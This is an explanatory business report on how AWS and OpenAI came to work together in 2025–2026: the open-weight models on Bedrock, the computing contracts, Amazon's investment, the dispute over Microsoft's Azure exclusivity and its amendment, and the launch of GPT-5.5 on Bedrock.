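AWS offered the models through two services, Bedrock and SageMaker JumpStart, which suited different customers. On Bedrock, AWS ran the models and the customer sent requests. A programmer could use Amazon's own interfaces or OpenAI's software library, as AWS showed in its launch post. SageMaker is the AWS service for building, training and running models, and JumpStart is its catalogue of ready-made ones. With JumpStart, the customer chose a type of machine, put the model on it and paid for the machine.

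SageMaker was the better choice for a company that wanted to change the model. The insurer could have trained gpt-oss-20b further on thousands of its past claims, so that the model learned the company's categories and style, and then run the altered version privately. AWS prominently advertised customisation, but Bedrock did not yet support it for these models, according to the technical listing included in Classmethod's *I tried out OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025), a test by a Japanese cloud consultancy two days after the launch. Amazon said some customisation features would come later.

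The Bedrock version was limited in other ways at first. Classmethod found that it could not stream answers word by word, so users had to wait for the complete answer. It was available only from AWS's data centres in Oregon, according to AWS's *OpenAI open weight models now in Amazon Bedrock and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025), while SageMaker offered the models in Ohio, Virginia, Mumbai and Tokyo. Neither service offered them in Europe, so a company that had to keep its data there could not use them through either one.

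AWS removed several of these limits over the next six weeks. On 19 August it enabled the models for every Bedrock user in the regions that had them, so customers no longer had to request access. On 3 September it updated its sample code to include streaming. On 18 September it added eight regions, which AWS's *OpenAI open weight models expand to new regions on Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists as Ireland, London, Milan, Stockholm, Mumbai, São Paulo, Tokyo and Virginia.

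### How the models compared with OpenAI's best

OpenAI built the two models to be cheap to run. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. It fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

OpenAI compared them with its own proprietary models, including o3, which it counted among its frontier systems, and the smaller o4-mini. It wrote in the launch post that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini on competition coding, general problem solving and the use of software tools, but was more cautious in the model card, writing that the model "approaches" o4-mini.

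How far gpt-oss-120b trailed o3 depended on the task. It nearly matched o3 on a set of health questions, but on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages it averaged 81.3 percent, against 85.2 for o4-mini and 88.8 for o3. It did worst in Yoruba, with 62.4 percent against o3's 78.0, which is unsurprising because OpenAI had trained it mostly on English.

These scores leave out some differences. The gpt-oss models handled only text, so the insurer could not have sent one a photograph of a damaged car. OpenAI recommended its API to customers who wanted to use images or built-in tools, and gpt-oss to those who wanted to customise a model and run it themselves. It warned in the model card that some businesses would need to add safeguards to match those built into its own service.

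In August 2025, the only OpenAI models on Bedrock were the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI did not offer these through its own API at launch, though it said it might later, so Bedrock and the API had no OpenAI models in common.

### AWS's claims about price

On launch day Garman wrote on LinkedIn that the models on Bedrock were three times as "price-performant" as the comparable model in Google's Gemini series and five times as much as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. CRN's *AWS CEO*, a trade magazine article, quotes the post. Price-performance is performance per dollar, so a weak model can score very well if it is cheap enough. A model that gets half as many answers right at a tenth of the price has five times the price-performance.

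Amazon published more than one set of figures. TipRanks quotes an Amazon blog post that gives Garman's two numbers, for the larger model only, and adds that the model was twice as price-performant as OpenAI's "o4". The copy of the announcement on Amazon's website gives higher figures for both models: 10 times for Gemini, 18 times for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 times for o4. PYMNTS quoted these figures in its report on the launch.

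All three numbers differ between the versions by similar factors, from 3.3 to 3.6. Amazon may have changed a single number on its own side, such as the price or score it used for gpt-oss, and recalculated all three comparisons, but it did not explain the difference. It also did not identify the tests, prices or Gemini model behind any of the figures, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them, and they are best read as a seller's advertising from August 2025.

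Classmethod's test supports the more modest claim that the models were cheap. Bedrock charged $0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, compared with $15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Amazon's Nova Lite was cheaper than both, at $0.24. In a trial with one prompt, gpt-oss-120b also generated text more than twice as fast as Sonnet 4. However, Classmethod did not systematically grade the answers or test Gemini or DeepSeek-R1.

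### The customers AWS and OpenAI named

By November 2025 the two companies were saying that the open-weight models had "thousands of customers" on Bedrock. In the announcement of the computing contract, OpenAI named six: Bystreet, Comscore, Peloton, Thomson Reuters, Triomics and Verana Health. Comscore measures media audiences, Peloton makes exercise bikes, and Thomson Reuters publishes news and legal information, so the models had users outside the technology industry.

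The companies did not say what any of the six had built or how much each had spent. They wrote that customers were using the models for "agentic workflows, coding, scientific analysis, mathematical problem-solving, and more". Amazon had listed the same four uses in its August announcement, before customers had had time to use the models.

The total is also hard to interpret because the companies did not define a customer, though thousands of users would be a respectable share of the tens of thousands of customers Amazon said Bedrock had that August. AWS had switched the models on for everyone within two weeks of the launch, so a business that tried a single prompt may have counted the same as one that ran the models all day.

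## Contracts and filings: OpenAI rents from Amazon and Amazon invests in OpenAI

On 3 November 2025, almost nine years after it announced its move to Azure, OpenAI said it would rent computers from AWS again. In February 2026 it agreed to rent far more of them, and Amazon agreed to buy shares in OpenAI. Amazon had to describe the February deal to the US securities regulator, so more of its terms are public than those of any earlier agreement between the two companies, although Amazon blacked out some of the most important terms.

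### The computing contract of November 2025

OpenAI committed to spending $38 billion with AWS for access to hundreds of thousands of recent Nvidia GPUs (GB200s and GB300s). It could also add tens of millions of CPUs, the ordinary processors that agents need to run other software. AWS was to connect the GPUs on a single fast network, the kind OpenAI had gone to Azure for in 2016.

OpenAI wrote that it would start using AWS's machines immediately, to run ChatGPT and to train new models. The companies aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026, and OpenAI could expand further in 2027 and beyond. They did not say what would happen if AWS missed the target.

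News reports, such as RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*, described this as a seven-year contract. OpenAI wrote less precisely that the $38 billion agreement would have "continued growth over the next seven years", which could mean either that it would spend that sum over seven years or that it expected to add to it. The press reading is more natural.

The contract put no frontier model on Bedrock, and the insurer could buy nothing new from AWS the day after the announcement.

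### When the talks began

On the day of the April 2026 launch, Garman told a technology newsletter that the partnership had been in motion for "the last six to nine months" (Heath, 2026, *How Amazon got OpenAI back*). Counting back from 28 April, that puts the start between 28 July and 28 October 2025. OpenAI released its open-weight models a week after 28 July, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal on 28 October.

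The later date leaves only six days to negotiate the computing contract. If Garman was including that contract, the talks more likely began in the summer. But he then talked about getting OpenAI's technology to AWS customers, so he may have meant only when the work on products began. In that case, talks about computing could have begun earlier.

Amazon and OpenAI had been in contact since at least 2023. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract for most of its investment, refers to a mutual non-disclosure agreement between them that took effect on 23 May 2023, only four months after OpenAI confirmed Azure as the exclusive cloud for all its workloads. Companies usually sign such an agreement before they show each other confidential information. This one's purpose is not public, and many lead to nothing, so it is weak evidence that the companies were discussing a cloud deal in 2023.

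The investment talks became public in December 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon might invest at least $10 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (Roytburg, 2025). Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) put the figure at up to $50 billion. Bloomberg's single unnamed source also described a larger computing contract and a plan for Amazon to use OpenAI's models in its own products. The companies announced all of this a month later.

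### The February 2026 expansion

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and AWS expanded the $38 billion contract by $100 billion over eight years. As part of the expansion, OpenAI committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, roughly the electrical output of two large nuclear reactors. AI companies often describe data centres by their power use because the power supply limits how many chips they can run.

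The November announcement was about Nvidia's chips, while the new commitment covered two generations of Amazon's own, Trainium3 and Trainium4. OpenAI wrote that it expected Trainium4 deliveries to begin in 2027. If customers want Amazon's chips, AWS can keep more of the money from renting them out than from renting out Nvidia GPUs, which it has to buy at Nvidia's price.

Amazon therefore had reason to want a famous customer for Trainium. Analysts whom Roytburg cited in December thought both companies made the deal out of necessity, because OpenAI needed cash and Amazon needed proof that its chips mattered. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the company's announcement that he was excited about OpenAI "choosing to go big on our custom AI silicon".

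OpenAI's commitment may depend on how well the chips work. Amazon wrote in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the regulator for the first quarter, that the expanded contract "includes contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", but did not explain what these were. Most likely, Amazon promised a certain level of performance and OpenAI has some remedy if the chips fall short. OpenAI would have had good reason to ask for a remedy, since it was committing to a chip that Amazon had not yet delivered to anyone.

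The two companies also agreed to develop customised models that Amazon's teams could use in products for the public. These would complement the Nova models Amazon already had for this purpose. Tom's Hardware named Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as one of the products. Amazon would therefore be OpenAI's customer as well as its supplier and shareholder, but the companies did not publish what Amazon would pay for the models. The rest of the partnership covered the Stateful Runtime Environment and the right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents.

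### Yearly averages and actual spending

The $38 billion over seven years averages about $5.4 billion a year, and the $100 billion over eight years averages $12.5 billion. While the two periods overlap, OpenAI would pay AWS almost $18 billion a year on average. AWS's sales in the first quarter of 2026 were $37.6 billion, according to Amazon (2026), a rate of about $150 billion a year. OpenAI's average payments would be about 12 percent of that.

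OpenAI almost certainly paid less than the average in the first year, because cloud customers generally pay for machines once they can use them, and AWS was still installing these. The average is only slightly misleading for the November contract, because AWS planned to have everything in place within 14 months. If capacity grew steadily until then and stayed level afterwards, OpenAI would then pay about $5.9 billion a year.

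The average could be much further from the actual annual payments for the $100 billion expansion. If OpenAI's use grew steadily for four years and then stayed level for another four, it would pay about $2 billion in the first year and almost $17 billion in each of the last four, compared with an average of $12.5 billion. The four years of growth are an assumption because the companies have not published a schedule, but Trainium4 could not contribute before 2027.

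OpenAI may also take longer than eight years to spend the $100 billion, for example if AWS delivers late. Amazon wrote in the same quarterly report that the timing of its revenue from long-term contracts depends on how much customers use and on its own performance, and can extend beyond a contract's original duration.

### The $50 billion investment and its conditions

Amazon was the largest investor in a $110 billion funding round, in which Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, each put in $30 billion. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion with it. Amazon's $50 billion would therefore buy about 6 percent of the company, compared with Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent in October 2025.

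The investment had two parts, under separate agreements. Amazon had to pay $15 billion on 31 March 2026, subject to the usual closing conditions. OpenAI did not disclose the conditions for the other $35 billion, but Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on the day of the announcement, outlines them. Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it chose. It would have to buy them all if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares on a US stock market.

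Amazon attached the contract to this filing but blacked out the definition of the milestones. Under the legible terms, OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of meeting them, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. The Information had reported that the conditions might include OpenAI reaching AGI, but the redaction makes this impossible to check. Amazon gave the standard reason for its redactions, that the information was "not material", although meeting the milestones could trigger a $35 billion payment.

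For a stock market listing, OpenAI had to notify Amazon at least six weeks before it expected its shares to start trading. Amazon then had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI made its registration documents public, whichever came later. OpenAI would normally have received the money before trading began.

The contract also fixed the price for both parts of the investment, at about $687.69 a share if the dollar amounts are divided by the numbers of shares. Amazon could still buy at the February price if OpenAI's value rose, and could decline to buy early if it fell. But once OpenAI listed or met the milestones, Amazon would have to buy at the February price even if OpenAI's value had fallen.

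The $35 billion commitment would end on 31 December 2028 if Amazon had not paid by then. Amazon also did not have to pay while OpenAI was insolvent or had agreed to sell itself to another company.

The $35 billion commitment would also end automatically if the companies' joint collaboration agreement ended. That agreement, one of two commercial agreements Amazon and OpenAI signed that day, was for making services that use OpenAI's models available to Amazon and on AWS. The other was mainly for renting AWS's computers to OpenAI, and the legible text of the contract contains no such rule for it. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a news summary, describes the rule less specifically, as a link to the "cloud partnership".

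So OpenAI could have lost $35 billion of funding if its plans to sell through AWS collapsed, even if it kept renting AWS's machines. This suggests Amazon was investing partly to secure products for its customers. Amazon blacked out two further conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", so the funding may have depended on the rental agreement too.

### Does Amazon's money come back as revenue?

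Some investors worried about deals in which a supplier finances its own customer. Suppose Amazon pays OpenAI $15 billion for shares, and OpenAI spends that money on AWS. Amazon gets its cash back and keeps the shares, and AWS can report $15 billion in sales. Amazon does not record the share purchase as an expense, because it has swapped one asset for another. AWS's growth then seems to come from customer demand, even though Amazon supplied the money.

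Amazon still has to pay for the chips and electricity needed to provide the computing. The deal also concentrates its risk. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose the value of its OpenAI shares and a very large customer at the same time, and would have to find someone else to use the machines.

Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership* suggested in February that OpenAI's spending on Trainium might cover Amazon's investment. Amazon's $50 billion is half of the $100 billion expansion and 36 percent of the $138 billion that OpenAI had promised AWS in total. Even if OpenAI spent all of Amazon's money at AWS, it would need another $88 billion from its customers, lenders or other investors.

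Investors were concerned about OpenAI's deals before Amazon invested. Associated Press' *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025) reported that OpenAI had recently taken on more than $1 trillion in obligations without making a profit, and that some investors disliked the "circular" nature of its deals. Altman had dismissed such worries the week before on a podcast with Nadella. "Revenue is growing steeply," he said. "We are taking a forward bet that it's going to continue to grow."

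If Altman's bet on future revenue succeeds, the circularity will matter much less, because OpenAI will be able to pay AWS with money from its own customers. But he was responding to doubts about whether OpenAI could afford its contracts, and in the years before that revenue arrives, a supplier's sales figures can still give a misleading picture of demand.

Jassy spoke more directly about demand in February, when he said that "lots of developers and companies" were eager to run services on AWS using OpenAI's models. If so, some of the computing that OpenAI rented would serve paying AWS customers, though he did not say how much. In October he told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). OpenAI is one of those customers, so his remark does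 not show how much of the demand Amazon was financing.

Amazon has a more explicit arrangement of this kind with Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor in which it also owns a stake. After March 2026, Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic in stages that depend on how much computing capacity Amazon has delivered. The legible parts of the OpenAI contract do not tie Amazon's payments to computing in this way.

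### What Amazon paid and recorded in 2026

Amazon paid the first $15 billion in the first quarter, as planned. At the end of March it valued its shares in private companies, excluding those it accounts for by a different method, at $48.1 billion, up from $16.2 billion three months earlier. Anthropic's preferred stock made up $32.0 billion of this. The remaining $16.1 billion is enough to include the OpenAI shares at about the $15 billion Amazon had paid.

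Amazon changes the recorded value of such shares only when it can observe a new price, such as in a later funding round, or when it judges that they have lost value. It reported a $12.3 billion gain from price changes that quarter, which it attributed primarily to Anthropic. OpenAI cannot have contributed much to Amazon's profit at that point, except as an AWS customer.

Amazon also wrote that the most it could lose on such investments was generally their recorded value plus any money it had promised but not yet paid. For OpenAI, that came to about $50 billion at the end of March. The figure excludes data centres that AWS was building to meet OpenAI's orders.

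According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon told the regulator on 31 July that it had paid another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon had paid in full within about five months of signing, almost two and a half years before the deadline.

Amazon did not say why it had paid. OpenAI had not gone public, so either it had met the secret milestones or Amazon had chosen to buy early. Amazon seems to have chosen to buy early for at least the first of the two instalments. If OpenAI had met the milestones, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares within days, but it bought only about two-fifths of them in the second quarter. We can't be certain, because the contract also allowed a partial purchase if the law prevented Amazon from buying everything at once, and Amazon blacked out part of the clause on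 milestones.

Once Amazon had paid the $35 billion, the investment's link to the joint collaboration agreement no longer mattered, because OpenAI could not lose the money if the plans to sell its products through AWS failed.

OpenAI's computing commitment to Amazon is harder to trace. At the end of March, AWS customers and others had committed to buying about $364 billion of services that Amazon had not yet counted as revenue. By the end of September the total was $578 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). OpenAI's $138 billion would be more than a third of the March total if Amazon included all of it, but Amazon's March report did not break the total down by customer.

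Some of the later increase may also come from OpenAI. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) named OpenAI among more than twenty organisations that had signed new agreements with AWS since the previous results. Amazon did not give the agreement's size or purpose, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had expanded its computing contract again.

By then Amazon's spending was worrying its investors. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after paying for property and equipment, was negative $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. That figure excludes the $50 billion for OpenAI's shares, because free cash flow does not include investments in other companies. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading when it published the results, even though AWS's sales had grown 39 percent, their fastest rate in nearly five years.

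## Statements and unnamed sources: the dispute over selling OpenAI through AWS

In addition to computer rental and a share purchase, the February 2026 agreement gave AWS the right to sell two OpenAI products. AWS would offer the Stateful Runtime Environment, which the companies were building together, through Bedrock. AWS would also be what OpenAI called the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents. Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times (FT) reported that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit.

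### What AWS gained the right to sell

The runtime is where an agent does its work, while Frontier is for companies managing many agents. The insurer might have one agent to handle claims, another to look for fraud and a third to answer brokers' questions. It could use Frontier to set which records each agent may see and to track what they do. The companies' description of the runtime left even buyers unsure of the difference, so The Information published an explanation the following week.

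AWS's exclusive right to Frontier did not stop OpenAI from selling it too, so the insurer could buy it from OpenAI or AWS but not from Google. On a plain reading, the insurer could not buy it from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, either. Yet Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement issued the same day that Frontier would continue to run on Azure. On that reading, Microsoft would host Frontier without being able to sell it, while AWS, its main rival, could.

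Reporters disagreed about where Frontier would run when AWS sold it. GeekWire understood that it would run on Microsoft's cloud whoever sold it. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) reported that the models would run through Bedrock for customers who bought from Amazon and on Azure for those who bought from OpenAI. Axios had first reported that both groups would use Microsoft's cloud, then corrected the story, which suggests that someone with knowledge of the deal had objected. GeekWire's version is closer to the wording of the joint statement, which lists Frontier among OpenAI's "first party products", though a copy sold by AWS may no longer have counted as one.

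### One agent task, step by step

The joint statement kept stateless APIs on Azure, including any stateless calls that resulted from the work with Amazon. Whether the runtime would make such calls depends on how an agent works. OpenAI and AWS had not published the system's internal design, but this example fits OpenAI's description of it and the usual way of building agents. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer tells an agent to settle a claim for a burst pipe.

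1. The runtime opens a record of the task. It notes who gave the instruction, which of the insurer's systems the agent may use, and that the agent may pay out up to $5,000 without approval.
2. The runtime sends the model the instruction, the rules and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to look up the customer's policy.
3. The runtime checks that the agent has permission, fetches the policy from the insurer's database and saves it in the record.
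4. The runtime sends the model the instruction again, together with the model's first reply and the policy. The model replies that the policy covers burst pipes and proposes to pay $8,000.
5. The amount is over the limit, so the runtime saves the work and asks a manager, who approves the payment two days later.
6. The runtime sends the model the whole record, including the approval. The model replies with a payment instruction, and the runtime carries it out.

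The claims handler used a stateful service, which stored the handler's one instruction for two days. But the model ran three times, in steps 2, 4 and 6, and did not need to retain anything between runs, because the runtime sent it all the earlier material each time. A programmer using a stateless API would have sent much the same three requests.

The published terms support both readings. In October 2025 the companies wrote that "API products" developed with third parties would be exclusive to Azure. That rule concerns what a customer buys, and the insurer would be buying an agent service. In February they wrote about "stateless API calls to OpenAI models", which sounds more like a rule about what happens inside the product. This wording also implies that they expected the Amazon partnership to produce some stateless calls. They may have meant the three model runs in the example, or only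 calls from customers who bought the agent service and also wanted the ordinary API.

It is also debatable whether the runtime's requests to the model are API calls. If AWS operates the runtime and the model as one system, customers cannot send requests directly to the model. But engineers routinely use the term API for connections between parts of a single system.

If Microsoft was right, the runtime would have had to send the customer's details from AWS to a Microsoft data centre in steps 2, 4 and 6, and wait each time for the answer. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) that Microsoft would be paid for this use if the Amazon product passed calls to a model on Azure. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, which summarises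 a report by The Information, states that AWS and OpenAI planned to run the models entirely on AWS.

### The lawsuit report of 18 March

Many readers learned of the FT's report through other outlets, including Reuters. Tanna's Reuters article, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, noted that the agency could not immediately verify the report. The most quoted lines, "We know our contract" and "We will sue them if they breach it," came from someone the FT described only as familiar with Microsoft's position. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* calls this person a Microsoft employee, but the FT's description would also fit an outside lawyer, although the person did say "us" when referring to Microsoft.

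The threat was conditional, and the person did not say that OpenAI or Amazon had already broken the contract. The runtime was not yet on sale, and the FT's sources said the three companies were still negotiating.

Unnamed sources also described both sides' arguments. Microsoft's executives reportedly thought the plan was technically unworkable. According to TechSpot's summary, they believed nobody could build a business system on this scale without stateless calls underneath. OpenAI answered that Microsoft's rights covered only stateless access, and that OpenAI could build other products with third parties as long as they were not primarily APIs.

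The example of the burst pipe suggests that Microsoft had the stronger engineering argument. That would not have been enough to win in court, because a court would have had to decide whether "stateless API" in the contract meant the product or the calls inside it. According to Tanna's summary, Microsoft's executives said that the plan would break the spirit of the agreement, "if not the letter". If that is accurate, they were not certain that it would break the letter either, and a court would start there. Bickley thought the agreement lacked clarity in several places, "likely by design".

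Microsoft was more restrained on the record. Its spokesperson told PYMNTS that the company was confident OpenAI understood the importance of "living up to this legal obligation", meaning Azure's exclusivity over stateless APIs. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Considers Suing to Halt Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* also cites a source on OpenAI's side, who thought Microsoft was unlikely to sue because a case would invite scrutiny while regulators were investigating its cloud business. That source had an obvious interest in making the threat look empty. TechSpot noted that Microsoft did not deny it was considering a lawsuit.

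The claim that Microsoft might sue comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper, though other outlets repeated it. It is still credible, because Microsoft had the chance to deny it and instead publicly mentioned a legal obligation.

Amazon was careful about its wording even before the FT's report. Its talking points let sales and marketing staff say the runtime "is powered by" OpenAI's models, but not that it "enables access to" them, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026), a news summary from 12 March. "Enables access" would have fairly described an API, the one thing AWS could not sell. The instruction shows that Amazon saw the legal risk, though cautious lawyers might have issued it even if the company was sure of its case.

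Because $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on the companies' joint collaboration agreement, a court order against the new products could have cost OpenAI much more than the sales. Bickley said that the whole $50 billion depended on the delivery of Frontier, but the legible parts of Amazon's filings do not show that.

### Was "stateful" only a legal device?

Runtime wrote that the design had looked like "a clever way to circumvent" Microsoft's exclusivity. Anthony Liguori, a principal engineer at AWS, told the newsletter on the day of the April launch that stateful agents really were the best architecture for businesses. He argued that keeping an agent's context in the cloud can be more secure than storing it locally, which matters most to regulated industries and to large companies where different employees are allowed to see different records. He also said stateful agents were easier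 to chain together for long tasks.

A customer could get many of these advantages without the new product. The insurer could keep the record of the burst-pipe claim in its own AWS account, write its own software for the permissions and approvals, and call OpenAI's stateless API when it needed the model. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the runtime as a way to spare developers this work.

Liguori acknowledged that AWS had no equivalent product for the models of Anthropic, until then its closest AI partner. AWS had built the design only for OpenAI, whose ordinary API it could not sell. That is odd if the design was best for every business. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had engineers working on it with AWS.

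Later events support Liguori. The companies kept working on the design after the legal reason for it disappeared on 27 April. Haranas (2026), in *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*, reports that in September AWS's chief AI and technology officer, Matt Wood, described an "ongoing engineering project" with OpenAI on fully managed agents that might run for weeks or years. The companies would be unlikely to spend months extending a product if its only purpose was to get round a rule that no longer existed.

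AWS also had a commercial reason to prefer stateful agents. Bickley warned that a company would find it hard to leave AWS once its important work ran through agents whose data and history were there.

### The interview of 24 April

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed Altman and Garman on 24 April, three days before the terms changed, and published the conversation after the launch. The interview records how the two chief executives described the product while Microsoft's exclusivity was still in force.

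Thompson said AWS was packaging OpenAI's models inside its own system for running agents, with identity, permissions and logging. He suggested that the pitch was not simply that the models were available in AWS, adding "I don't think that's allowed". Altman called his description of the product "pretty good". He also agreed that Azure customers had direct access to the API and that the Amazon product was distinct.

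Garman was just as careful about Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's existing set of parts for building agents. When Thompson said that customers could not use it with OpenAI, Garman agreed, then corrected himself. He said some customers already did, but by calling OpenAI directly, "not natively inside of Bedrock".

Altman made one technical remark that would have helped OpenAI in court. He said he no longer thought of the model and the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory, as "entirely separable things". OpenAI increasingly trained its models to work with the harness. If the two are one product, it makes less sense to single out the calls between them. Altman admitted that this view was in his interest. Garman's account helped OpenAI less, because he said customers could do many of the same things with OpenAI's APIs and AWS as separate services, though with more effort.

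Thompson asked whether the product's scope would cause trouble later. Altman said he felt very good about it "as a way to start" and that things would evolve. He probably knew that they would change soon. The Information, citing people who had spoken to leaders at both companies, later reported that Altman and Nadella had held a series of meetings in recent weeks to settle the dispute. Thompson didn't know a change was coming, and when he heard on Sunday night that Microsoft would announce something in the morning, he wondered whether it might be a lawsuit.

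### The amendment of 27 April

Microsoft announced a new agreement instead, and OpenAI published the same five points. The first gave AWS what it needed by allowing OpenAI to serve all its products to customers "across any cloud provider". It no longer mattered whether a product was stateful or whether it was an API. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) thought Microsoft was approving what was already happening. That is true of the agent products, but AWS had not been able to offer the ordinary API before the new agreement.

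The same point kept Microsoft as OpenAI's primary cloud partner and promised Azure the first release of each product, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" what the product needs. Read literally, both conditions have to hold, so Microsoft would keep its priority if it could support a product but declined to. Both Foley and w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access* (2026) took it to mean that either condition was enough, which makes more commercial sense. The companies did not say how long Azure's head start would last, so AWS customers could wait an hour or six months for a new product.

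Under the second point, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft and OpenAI had still described it as exclusive in February. OpenAI could now give similar rights to other companies, including cloud providers that want to run the models on their own machines.

The third and fourth points concern payments the two companies had been making to each other. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the end of these payments as what Microsoft received in exchange for giving up exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, but the total is now capped.

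The companies published neither the percentage nor the maximum. CNBC's unnamed source put the rate at 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026). The Information reported a cap of $38 billion, and Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion. Together these figures imply that OpenAI would otherwise have paid $135 billion, which at 20 percent means revenue of $675 billion by the end of 2030. If OpenAI's revenue over the period is below $190 billion, it will never reach the cap and will save nothing. (This assumes that the rate applies to all its revenue and that earlier payments do not count towards the cap.)

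OpenAI's payments also became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a finding that it had reached AGI could no longer end them early. Microsoft no longer had to worry about how a panel of experts would define AGI.

The fifth point, that Microsoft would continue to share in OpenAI's growth as a major shareholder, changed nothing. Thompson thought it was the most important of the five.

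### Why Microsoft might have agreed

Thompson argued that exclusivity had begun to hurt Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Exclusivity gave Azure an advantage over other clouds, but many businesses wanted to use AI models on the cloud they already had, and Anthropic was winning customers by being available there. As a shareholder in OpenAI, Microsoft therefore stood to gain from sales that Azure would lose.

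The sums make this plausible. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. February's funding round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, which would make the same stake worth about $197 billion. A further rise of 20 percent in OpenAI's value would add about $39 billion, slightly more than the reported cap on all of OpenAI's payments through 2030. That gain would be on paper, not in cash, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how much business the company expected Azure to lose.

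Microsoft also needed OpenAI to be able to pay its bills. Foley reports that Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, of which 45 percent, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Selling through AWS would help OpenAI earn the money to pay for its orders. A lawsuit would have made it harder for OpenAI to pay, by putting Amazon's remaining investment at risk and, as the FT pointed out, casting doubt on OpenAI's plans to list its shares, so Microsoft might have lost money even if it had won the case.

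Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm that published Foley's article, suggested other motives. Wes Miller thought the change might distract regulators who were worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic. He thought Microsoft could now choose the best models on the market, and OpenAI would have to be among the best to attract cloud providers.

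The amendment made Amazon's agent product less distinctive, though Amazon was not a party to it and gave up nothing under it. Until 27 April, that product was to be the only way to use OpenAI's frontier models natively on a cloud other than Azure. After that date, AWS could also sell the ordinary API, and so could Google if OpenAI agreed.

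## Product documents: what reached Bedrock in April 2026 and afterwards

OpenAI and AWS used the new terms within a day, putting OpenAI's models, Codex, and Bedrock Managed Agents into limited preview on 28 April. The models and Codex probably depended on the amendment, because customers reach both through Bedrock's API. AWS may have been ready so quickly because Managed Agents already needed OpenAI's models to run on Bedrock.

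### Which model was ready on launch day

The companies described the launch differently. OpenAI wrote that it was launching its models on Bedrock, "including our best frontier model GPT‑5.5". Axios reported that Garman said on stage that GPT-5.4 was available in preview immediately and GPT-5.5 was coming soon. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* also describes GPT-5.4 as the available model.

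Garman's account is more reliable here because he was telling an audience what worked that day on a service his own company ran, while OpenAI was describing the offering as a whole. GPT-5.5 was also very new. Altman had said in the Stratechery interview four days earlier that it "just came out". AWS made both models generally available on 1 June, so the difference mattered for less than five weeks.

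Few customers could use either model at first. Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told reporters at the event that building with the models was "as easy as a click of a button now", according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026). But most customers could only submit a sign-up form, on which OpenAI wrote that they would get access "soon". Quartz (2026) reported that all AWS customers could expect access within weeks. This was true of the models and Codex, but not of Managed Agents.

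### One request, from the insurer's account to its bill

Suppose that in June 2026 the insurer's claims software sends GPT-5.5 an accident report to summarise. The programmer has set OpenAI's software library to use Bedrock's address in Ohio and supplied a key, as in the sample code in AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 models, and Codex*.

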